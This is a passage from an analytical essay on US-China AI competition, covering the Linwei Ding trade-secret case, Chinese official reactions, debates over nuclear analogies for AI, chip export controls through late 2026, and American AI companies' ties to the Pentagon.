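The judge, Vince Chhabria, disagreed. On August 20, 2026, he threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

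Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

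The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* argues that without the espionage counts, which made the case geopolitical, this is a serious but ordinary theft. That is right as a matter of law, but Chhabria ruled on what Ding knew and intended, not on who might have gained. A startup selling supercomputers in China will have trouble avoiding state-owned customers, so Zhisuan could have helped the Chinese government without anyone planning it. Kot described the same problem in the chip trade, but there BIS could respond by restricting the whole country, while a prosecutor has to prove one person's state of mind.

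### What Beijing said about it

Chinese business readers could follow the case against Ding from the start. In March 2024 the Chinese outlet Caixin carried Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024). A day later, Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) summarized the charges factually, without defending him or attacking Washington.

Beijing's clearest statement came much later, on October 20, 2026, and responded to sanctions the US State Department had imposed a day earlier on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The department used a law that lets the executive branch punish foreign companies for significant theft of trade secrets, so it did not have to prove to a jury that the Chinese government stood to benefit. MOFCOM accused Washington of hyping "so-called" theft and stigmatizing Chinese companies. It attributed the rapid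 growth of Chinese AI to long work in basic research, steady investment, and a combination of independent innovation and open cooperation. It demanded that Washington correct its mistake and promised "necessary measures" if it did not, but ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) notes that MOFCOM did not specify them.

MOFCOM did not name Ding or dispute any fact from the trial. It responded to a much broader accusation, that theft explains China's progress in AI, which the PDF files of one engineer could hardly prove. The State Department had made a narrower accusation, that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft.

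MOFCOM also did not make the usual charge that the United States overstretches national security. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry made that charge the same day about a reported order for American government agencies to stop using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools. Beijing can answer a software ban this way by saying that an ordinary product poses no threat, but the charge is a weak response to an accusation of theft, which any country may punish without invoking national security. MOFCOM therefore had to deny the theft, or at least deny that it mattered.

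It is more surprising that MOFCOM ignored the acquittal. Two months earlier, an American judge had found that prosecutors failed to connect Ding's crime to the Chinese government, a finding that was very useful to Beijing. But the same ruling upheld the theft convictions, so MOFCOM would have had trouble quoting it while referring to "so-called" theft. Ding was also awkward to defend, since he had allegedly deceived the Chinese investors as well as Google. And MOFCOM's job is to speak for Chinese companies, while until October 2026 the case had punished only one man.

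### The China Initiative as a contrast

Beijing had found earlier American prosecutions much easier to criticize. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its best-known defendants were university scientists of Chinese origin, and prosecutors often accused them of hiding ties to Chinese institutions rather than passing on secrets. The Wire China describes the cases against academics as mostly failures. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Biden administration ended the program the next month.

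The Chinese foreign ministry denounced the program as an abuse of national security that harmed Chinese Americans and scientific exchange. American rights groups were making much the same criticism, which gave the ministry's position independent support. Ding Di made a similar complaint in scholarly terms in a 2023 article.

Chinese officials have kept using that language since the program ended. In July 2026, after the Defense Department put Chinese research institutions on a sanctions list, MOFCOM accused Washington of having "politicized, weaponized and instrumentalized" scientific cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026).

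Linwei Ding's case does not fit this story well. The government's lawyer told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime, and the evidence concerned copied files and a false reference rather than a badly completed form. During a fundraising tour in 2023, Ding's part-time employee Wang Fei did compare their situation to the hardships of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left the United States during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s and later helped build China's missiles. Ding laughed it off and asked to drop the subject.

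### Calls to lock down the labs

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner used Ding's indictment in *Situational Awareness* to show how little skill a thief needed, even at Google. Aschenbrenner thought the leading AI companies were in effect handing their work to the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted them to protect their training methods as well as their model weights, because a rival who learned the methods could catch up without stealing a model. He proposed measures borrowed from weapons work, including data centers with no internet connection, secure rooms for researchers, strict staff vetting and, in time, direct government help.

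He supported this with a story from nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, settled on scarce heavy water instead, and fell behind.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further and proposed a new Manhattan Project. The proposal, the first of its recommendations to Congress, included long-term contracts for AI companies and priority in obtaining supplies. A year later President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He gave it to the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that designed the bomb. The order itself is more modest than the comparison suggests, joining the department's supercomputers to the government's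 scientific data so that researchers can use AI on problems such as energy and materials.

Aschenbrenner's essay, the commission's recommendation and the Genesis Mission carry very different authority, though from Beijing they may look like steps in a single plan. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI and spoke for himself, and the commission can only advise. Only the Genesis Mission was government policy, and it was not a secret race to build a superhuman machine. A careful Chinese analyst would rank American sources by authority, as foreign analysts do with Chinese ones.

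The comparison is also familiar in Chinese politics. The "whole-nation system" that Xi revived in 2019 owes its reputation largely to the Mao-era programs that produced an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite.

### Su and Jia against the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University attacked the nuclear comparison in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the nuclear analogy trap", 2025). Publication in a Peking University journal and support from a national research fund make the article respectable in China, but it is not an official reading of the American proposals. It does not discuss Aschenbrenner or the commission, and it predates the Genesis Mission.

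The opponents Su and Jia name mostly want restraint. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for limits on the open release of powerful AI. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wanted to draw on nuclear arms control to stop an AI arms race, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. So Su and Jia argue at least as much against modeling AI arms control on nuclear arms control as against an American AI race.

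Su and Jia accept that AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, can shift the balance of power, and could cause a catastrophe. But nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses. AI, they say, advances through open sharing and becomes valuable only as it spreads into many kinds of work, and in that respect they find it closer to solar power.

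The risks also differ. Nuclear inspectors know what the danger is but not where it is, which Su and Jia call "information asymmetry". With AI, nobody can say in advance what the danger will be, let alone where, which they call "common ignorance". The nuclear powers could compete with each other and still agree to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Su and Jia see no such agreed limit for AI.

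The first of the two mistakes Su and Jia identify is the "disruptive technology" error (颠覆性技术误区), which is to group AI with nuclear weapons because both stand out from the other technologies of their time. Being exceptional in this way gives a government no basis for deciding what to do. They call the comparison an analogy based on similar differences, and think it may be the most misleading kind of analogy.

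Su and Jia expect the Manhattan Project comparison to do three kinds of harm. It reinforces the belief that AI will overturn the international order, before anyone has shown that it will. It also quickly turns AI into a security matter, and states tend to develop security technology in secret with few participants, so open models start to look like gifts to an enemy. Finally, a government absorbed by AI may neglect other fields and miss the next important technology. Su and Jia recall that many experts doubted AI's transformative power as late as 2022.

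That last example now weakens their argument. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures and begun to do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, so the belief that AI is exceptional no longer depends on a comparison with the bomb. The point about secrecy has held up better, and it applies directly to Aschenbrenner's proposals, which Su and Jia never mention. Szilard's silence worked because the Germans had made a mistake and had few other places to find the right number. Secrecy at one AI laboratory achieves less, because Chinese companies publish strong models of their own, but it still has some value. Google had never published the documents that Ding copied, and he evidently thought that they, or at least what he had learned at Google, would impress investors.

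The "Cold War" error (冷战误区) is to read the US-China rivalry as a repeat of the US-Soviet one. The Soviet and American blocs barely traded, and each treated the other's gain as its own loss, whereas China and the United States depend on each other's markets and supply chains in a world with more than two centers of power. Su and Jia fear that the slogan of "winning the technology competition" will turn disputes over development and technical rules into a struggle over the world order, and so help bring about the arms race it describes.

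They add several reasons why nuclear controls would not transfer to AI:

- Frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments toward nuclear agreements. AI has had no comparable crisis, and invoking the bomb as a warning draws attention to military uses at the expense of everything else.
- Inspectors can watch uranium, plutonium and large plants. AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which are harder to contain.
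- Two superpowers dominated the nuclear treaties. AI rules need companies, technical bodies and many more states.
- The Non-Proliferation Treaty froze out latecomers. Countries that expect the same from AI rules have a reason to hurry before the rules arrive.

Su and Jia's example is an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into groups for the export of advanced chips and model weights. They see the rule as a technological blockade and attribute it to Cold War habits. They say that blockades speed up the development of domestic substitutes, and cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost open-weight models had surprised Americans that winter. They allow that DeepSeek may not prove that China has broken through the controls, but argue that a model anyone can download makes a blockade ineffective.

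Su and Jia's argument is weakest on computing power. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, a few others make the machines that produce them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. This makes computing power more like uranium than Su and Jia allow. They mention that it became a bottleneck when large language models arrived, but only as an example of AI's unpredictability, and they do not ask whether the bottleneck makes AI easier to control. DeepSeek's published weights let other people run its models, but training the next one still requires the chips.

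Su and Jia think intelligent people make these mistakes partly out of habit. Several prominent scholars of AI and war spent years studying nuclear weapons, so the comparison comes easily to them. Su and Jia also accuse American hawks of deliberately promoting the Cold War analogy to mobilize the public and harden policy toward China. They do not examine Chinese uses of the same history.

Su and Jia want AI governance to begin with desecuritization. They argue that scholars should go back to how the technology works, agree on a more accurate picture of its risks, and explain it to the public through less frightening comparisons, such as electricity, the internet or food safety. Scholars should also keep present problems separate from talk of superintelligence, and governments should make decisions openly and avoid policy driven by fear. Su and Jia do not expect a single world regulator. They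 favor a patchwork of national and international rules that officials can revise as they learn, using tools such as risk assessments, audits and supervised trials of new systems. They hope talks among governments, companies and others will eventually turn this practice into shared global rules.

This leaves more room for cooperation with Washington than most Chinese writing on the chip controls does, but the cooperation would rely on flexible rules. Such rules suit risks that appear gradually and that regulators can correct afterwards, but not the dangers that worry Bengio, where there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure. Su and Jia's idea of common ignorance also weakens their case for flexibility, because a government that cannot tell how bad the worst outcome will be has a reason for stricter precautions as well as for calm.

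### How China guards its own researchers

Chinese authorities imposed their own barriers to scientific exchange while Chinese ministries complained about American ones. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States unless they had urgent business there. Those who went were to report their plans before leaving and brief officials on their return. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

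American conduct was reportedly one reason for the advice. Officials feared that Washington might have an executive arrested and use the prisoner in negotiations, as many Chinese believe it did in 2018, when Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request. They also worried that travelers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, a concern that did not depend on American conduct. The timing suggests that this second worry mattered a good deal, since the advice came to light weeks after DeepSeek's success showed Beijing that it had secrets worth keeping. These accounts rest on unnamed sources rather than a published order, so they are weaker evidence of motive than a ministry statement would be.

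Chinese law also defines espionage more broadly than the American statute that prosecutors used unsuccessfully against Linwei Ding. Since July 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests", and the foreign recipient does not have to be a government. If an engineer took similar files from a Chinese AI company to a startup in California, Chinese prosecutors could treat it as espionage without showing that the US government would benefit.

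## Chip policy in Trump's second term and the Chinese response, 2025 to 2026

The January 2025 rule that Su and Jia called a blockade was President Biden's last big move on chips. BIS announced the rule, the Framework for AI Diffusion, a week before Donald Trump took office. It let 18 close American partners buy advanced chips almost freely, kept the restrictions on China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped what the rest of the world could buy. It also created the first export controls on model weights, which covered only the most powerful models with unpublished weights.

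MOFCOM objected the same day. It repeated the charge about overstretching national security, pointed out that American technology companies and industry associations had also opposed the rule, and accused Biden's officials of ignoring them. Trump's officials did listen, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the protests from industry and American allies that preceded the announcement.

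### DeepSeek and the claim that controls had failed

A week after BIS announced the diffusion rule, DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, a very small sum by American standards.

Until then, Chinese critics of the controls had mostly made predictions, as Mao Ning did in October 2022, but DeepSeek gave them an example. Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that DeepSeek might change the nation's fortunes. In March 2025 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters at the annual session of the legislature that wherever there is a blockade there is a breakthrough, and wherever there is suppression there is innovation. Once a minister had said this publicly, lower officials could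 safely say that the controls had failed.

The example is weaker than Wang made it sound. DeepSeek's engineers found clever ways around the H800's slow connections, so the restrictions probably encouraged some of the efficiency. But the H800 was an American chip, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of what a very good team could do with the chips that the first rule allowed than of what it could do without them.

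People who train models in China were less optimistic than the diplomats. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years. Lin partly blamed a shortage of computing power.

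### The H20 and the backdoor affair

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China, because buyers might put the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

A month later the two governments met in Geneva and agreed to cancel most of the tariffs they had imposed on each other that spring. Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, described what happened next in a long post, translated in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Cui also advises MOFCOM through one of its expert groups, so the post is probably close to official thinking, though it is written under Cui's own name.

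The day after the Geneva statement, BIS declared that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It also warned companies about using American chips to train or run Chinese models. BIS soon softened its press release to a warning about "risks" but left the guidance unchanged. MOFCOM protested that Washington's hand had "stretched too far". Cui fairly describes this as a move from cutting off Huawei's supplies to driving away its customers as well. That explains why MOFCOM was angry even though BIS abandoned the diffusion rule that same month. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia can turn to Huawei, and the guidance threatened that option.

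In late May Washington also told three suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, reportedly because China was too slow to resume exports of rare earths. These metals are used in powerful magnets, and China refines most of the world's supply. In London in June, China agreed to approve qualified applications for rare-earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift a series of restrictions. Washington had always insisted that export controls were not negotiable because they were a matter of national security. Cui thinks the London deal was probably the first time it made any concession on them.

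The London deal made it easier to believe MOFCOM's claim that security was a pretext, because it is odd to give up a rule in exchange for magnets if that rule protects the country from a military threat. An American negotiator could answer that fighter jets need magnets too, but would then be conceding that security rules can be traded.

In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Washington would license the H20 after all. MOFCOM replied coolly that the Americans had offered this on their own initiative and should remove their other restrictions too. It thus did not treat the decision as a favor that China might have to return.

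On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or switch it off. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there was one. A commentary in *People's Daily* asked how it could trust the company, and a social media account linked to state television called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment.

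The worry had some basis in Washington. Senator Tom Cotton and several House members had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Cotton's bill would have required a way to verify a chip's location and required the Commerce Department to study whether to add other features. Cui overstates this, writing that the bill would have required tracking within 180 days and a remote shutdown feature within a year. A Chinese security official could still reasonably dislike buying chips that report their location to a foreign government.

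Chinese officials privately advised companies against buying the chips. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. According to the newspaper, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had helped to bring this about by saying on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which officials in Beijing took as an insult.

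Cui says that Beijing's attitude changed between July and August 2025, from hoping for looser controls to putting more weight on the security of the chips and on shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Cui lists several causes, including a deal that would give the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales in China. Another is a letter in which Representative John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy chips only slightly better than its own best ones and holding its total computing power below a tenth of America's. But the revenue deal became public on August 10 and Moolenaar's letter is dated August 25, so neither can explain a summons on July 31. They may have confirmed a decision Beijing had already made. Moolenaar's plan was also only one congressman's proposal, although it described the strategy Chinese officials had long suspected.

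### The 50 percent rule and Cui's defense of China's reply

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its blacklists to subsidiaries. Any company at least half owned by one or more listed organizations would face the same restrictions as its owners. This closed a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. By Cui's estimate, the rule also raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some American exporters complained that they could no longer tell whom they were allowed to supply. MOFCOM called the rule "extremely malicious".

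On October 9 MOFCOM published seven notices. The most important, Notice No. 61, required a Chinese license for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or rare-earth technology, and it too had a 50 percent ownership rule. Under the notice, MOFCOM would decide case by case whether to license rare earths meant for making the most advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses.

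American officials said the notices took them by surprise, which Cui doubts. By Cui's count, Washington had taken about 20 measures against China since the two sides met in Madrid in mid-September, and BIS had blacklisted another 16 Chinese organizations the day before the notices appeared. Cui therefore calls the Chinese rules a reply in kind rather than an escalation.

The legal side of the case is that China borrowed its tools from the United States. American law has long covered foreign products made with American technology, and foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. China had written both ideas into its regulations on dual-use goods in 2024 and now used them for the first time. Cui's other main argument is that the Chinese system is much smaller:

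| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Items under export control | Just over 900 | More than 3,000 |
| Organizations from the other country on the main blacklist | 74 | At least 1,103, from mainland China alone |
| Controls on goods made abroad | Certain rare-earth products | All categories |
| Controlled content that brings a foreign product under the rules | 0.1 percent of its value | Usually 25 percent, sometimes 10, and zero for some chip-related goods bound for China |

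Cui adds that the rare-earth rules do not single out any country. American civilian buyers could still apply for licenses on the same terms as anyone else. BIS, by contrast, sorts countries into four groups and puts China on all five lists within the second most restricted group. According to Cui, Beijing deliberately avoided naming the United States to leave room for talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used this last point against China, saying that rules aimed at everyone meant it was taking on the whole world. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the true American equivalent would be to require a license for every sale, anywhere, of any chip made with American technology, which Washington had not done. Cui asks in reply whether Americans would prefer a Chinese system that readily approved exports to friendly countries and presumed denial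 for hostile ones. This is a good debating point, but it does not answer Doshi, who was talking about how much trade the rules covered.

The table does not settle that either. It counts items, so a control on one obscure alloy counts as much as a control on a material that nearly every carmaker and defense company needs. The 0.1 percent threshold is also far stricter than the usual American one. Cui's claim that Washington refused licenses worth $545 billion between 2018 and 2023 has a similar weakness, because some of those sales might never have happened even if Washington had granted the licenses.

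Cui is more convincing about the origins of the rules. An American official told the *Financial Times* that nobody could have drafted something so complicated in two weeks, so the September rule must have been an excuse. Cui agrees that China had prepared for years. The Party called for laws that apply abroad in 2019, and the Export Control Law of 2020, the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 and the 2024 regulations each supplied part of the legal basis. Both accounts can be true, because Beijing had prepared the legal tools in advance and used them in response to American conduct, much as it did with the mineral licenses of 2023.

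Cui wanted the two governments to follow the practice of ordinary trade negotiations by adding no new restrictions during talks, scaling back old ones step by step, and not reversing what they had agreed. They did part of this. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, each side suspended its autumn rules for a year, and when the year ran out, both extended the suspensions. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the subsidiary rule on hold until January 10, 2027. On the day that notice took effect, China extended its own waivers by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

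### The H200 and China's import limits

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

This time Beijing was the obstacle to the exports. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, had told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong.

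By then, Beijing was preparing to let in some H200s. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, told Feng that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's shortage of computing power soon. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, American licenses allowed each company up to about 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

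By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months. Others were buying on the unofficial market, where a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still restricted, cost more than 20 million yuan.

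The Chinese government has not published its reasons for the limits, and the two agencies in charge did not answer Reuters' questions. Most reports attribute the limits to fear of depending on American technology, which fits the details better than the backdoor charge does. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training models and Chinese chips for inference, the everyday work of running them. A government that believed Washington could shut down Nvidia's chips would be unlikely to want the country's best models trained on them. The exception for training makes more sense if the government wants to protect Huawei's market without crippling Alibaba, because training is where Chinese chips are weakest.

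China's orders to its own industry are further evidence of this. Bresnick (2026) reports in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing had told data center operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to get half of their tools from domestic suppliers. Bresnick, who favors strict American controls, sees this as a plan to buy the best American chips while building replacements. Xi had recommended a similar mix in 2016.

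Beijing seems more relaxed about weaker products. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked large companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards they planned to buy and signaled that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A year earlier regulators had told companies to stop ordering a similar card. By late October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the new cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

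### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can rent time on chips in Malaysia instead of importing them. Bresnick notes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models in foreign data centers. Beijing's import limits do less harm to companies that can do this.

On November 16, 2026, BIS moved to close that route. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing rules on physical shipments, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It has two main parts:

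- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need a license because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

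Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the diffusion rule, which it had not enforced for a year and a half. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

The rule appeared three days before Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion" on November 17, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reported.

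Guo repeated accusations from October 2022 that Washington was overstretching national security and abusing export controls. Guo's complaint about interference in trade with other countries was also one China had already made at the WTO. But in 2022 Mao Ning had also talked about "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that the controls would backfire, and Xinhua's account of Guo's answer includes neither point. Guo's charge of "economic coercion" is milder and more practical, and Western governments have often made it against China.

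Guo also said that the rule went against understandings between the two countries, and Global Times quotes MOFCOM as saying that it went against the consensus between the two presidents. Mao had no such agreement to cite in 2022. By 2026 Beijing had a truce to protect and could hurt American industry if it failed, so it made sense to complain about a broken deal instead of an unjust world order. A single press briefing is limited evidence, though, especially one held two days before a summit that China was hosting.

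The summit went ahead on warm terms. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two men talked for about an hour on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect, and did not resolve their dispute over it.

MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. In its next move on chip materials, on November 24, it instead extended until January 27, 2027 the year-old suspension of its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's think tank, presented this as a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on dual-use exports to the American military stayed in force. MOFCOM may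 also have seen no reason to hurry, since the deadline for existing rentals does not arrive until mid-February.

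## American AI companies and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

While the US government was citing China's military-civil fusion as a reason for the chip controls, American AI companies were moving closer to their own military. Until January 2024 OpenAI did not allow military use of its models. By May 2026 it was one of eight companies with agreements to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Chinese writers have followed these deals closely, and they disagree about them more than about the chip controls. Some call the deals a threat to peace, and others recommend something similar for China.

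### OpenAI's new rules and the revolving door

*The Intercept*, an American news site, reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had rewritten its usage policy without announcing it. The old policy had banned any military use. The new one prohibited customers from using OpenAI's products to harm people, including by developing weapons, which left room for other military work. OpenAI was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software.

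Later that month Global Times ran a long article on the change for its Chinese readers and asked in a subheading whether OpenAI had opened "Pandora's box". The article took nearly all of its facts, and much of its alarm, from the American and British press. It described a "revolving door" between the industry and the Pentagon, citing people such as Craig Martell, who had left the ride-hailing company Lyft to head the Pentagon's AI office.

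The two Chinese experts in the article sounded less alarmed. Zhu Keli, who founded a research institute on the new economy, said that a system able to analyze intelligence and suggest decisions in real time would be a powerful help in battle, and only later warned of misuse. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, worried about wars in which only one side has people on the battlefield, but also said that whoever holds the high ground in AI will have the initiative in battle. Song's second point gives China at least as much reason to build military AI as to condemn OpenAI.

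In April 2025 Global Times wrote about what it called the "new military industry", meaning companies like Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and spy agencies, and Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous systems. Retired American officials used to join the big weapons makers, but many now join venture capital funds that invest in defense startups, so they profit when those startups win contracts. Palantir got about half its revenue from government contracts and spent nearly $5.8 million on lobbying in 2024, up from a little over $1 million in 2016. One of its advisers, Matthew Turpin, had been the China director on the White House's National Security Council and repeatedly said that the United States and China were in a cold war.

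Ding Di had explained American toughness on China by the votes it wins, and this account adds profit as a motive. It explains why a software company would talk up the Chinese threat, but not why generals and members of Congress would believe the company. Lü Xiang, an America specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the new companies immature and said that AI would need far more testing before anyone could safely build it into a command system.

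By then Beijing had sanctioned Anduril over arms sales to Taiwan. The company had received $300 million of a $360 million arms package for the island in June 2024. Chinese sanctions on American defense startups are therefore poor evidence of what Beijing thinks about AI in the American military.

Shi (2025) made the broadest criticism in *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'*, an English-language essay for *China Daily*. Shi, who teaches at a provincial Party school, warned that the alliance of Silicon Valley and the Pentagon could lower the threshold for war, blur responsibility and speed up arms races. Shi noted that military money had shaped Silicon Valley since the 1950s, and so did not treat the alliance as a betrayal of a peaceful past. Shi attributed the alliance to the usefulness of commercial AI to modern armies, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and China's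 own rapid progress in AI, a cause that Chinese critics of American policy seldom acknowledge.

### Companies as a military asset

In *Strategy and Power*, Zhang Luyao and Lu Chuanying (2024) took a much more practical view, asking what technology companies add to a country's military AI. Zhang was a doctoral student at Fudan University, and Lu was deputy director of an institute at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

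They divide the process into research, application and deployment. A traditional arms maker waits for an order, delivers the product and has little say in how the army uses it. The new companies take part in all three stages. They can quickly turn civilian products into military ones, and what they learn from the army also helps them sell to civilian customers. Palantir supplied Ukraine with software for analyzing the battlefield, and its chief executive visited President Zelensky to make a deal in person.

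Zhang and Lu then compare four countries. The United States and France involve technology companies throughout, and Zhang and Lu think both have done better as a result. Russia and Israel rely on defense ministries and established arms makers, which Zhang and Lu expect to hold them back. They recommend that governments adjust their relations with companies to fill the gaps in the old defense industry, and guide companies to align their business strategy with national security. They do not name China, but readers of a Chinese policy journal would likely understand that the advice applies to it.

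The comparison is less convincing than the advice. Zhang and Lu admit that the shortage of commercial partners has not yet caused Russia or Israel obvious trouble. Israel also ranks third in the world in the commercial AI index they cite, and it fielded AI weapons quickly while mostly ignoring its own startups.

Zhang and Lu are also ambivalent about companies with scruples. In 2018 Google pulled out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, after its employees protested. Zhang and Lu treat this as a difficulty that the Pentagon later overcame. But in discussing the deaths in Gaza, they complain that Israel had no companies to help its government with "moral reflection", though by their own account it was buying cloud services from Google and Amazon at the time. They also warn that companies may put their values or profits ahead of their government's strategy.

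### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon had such a conflict in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused.

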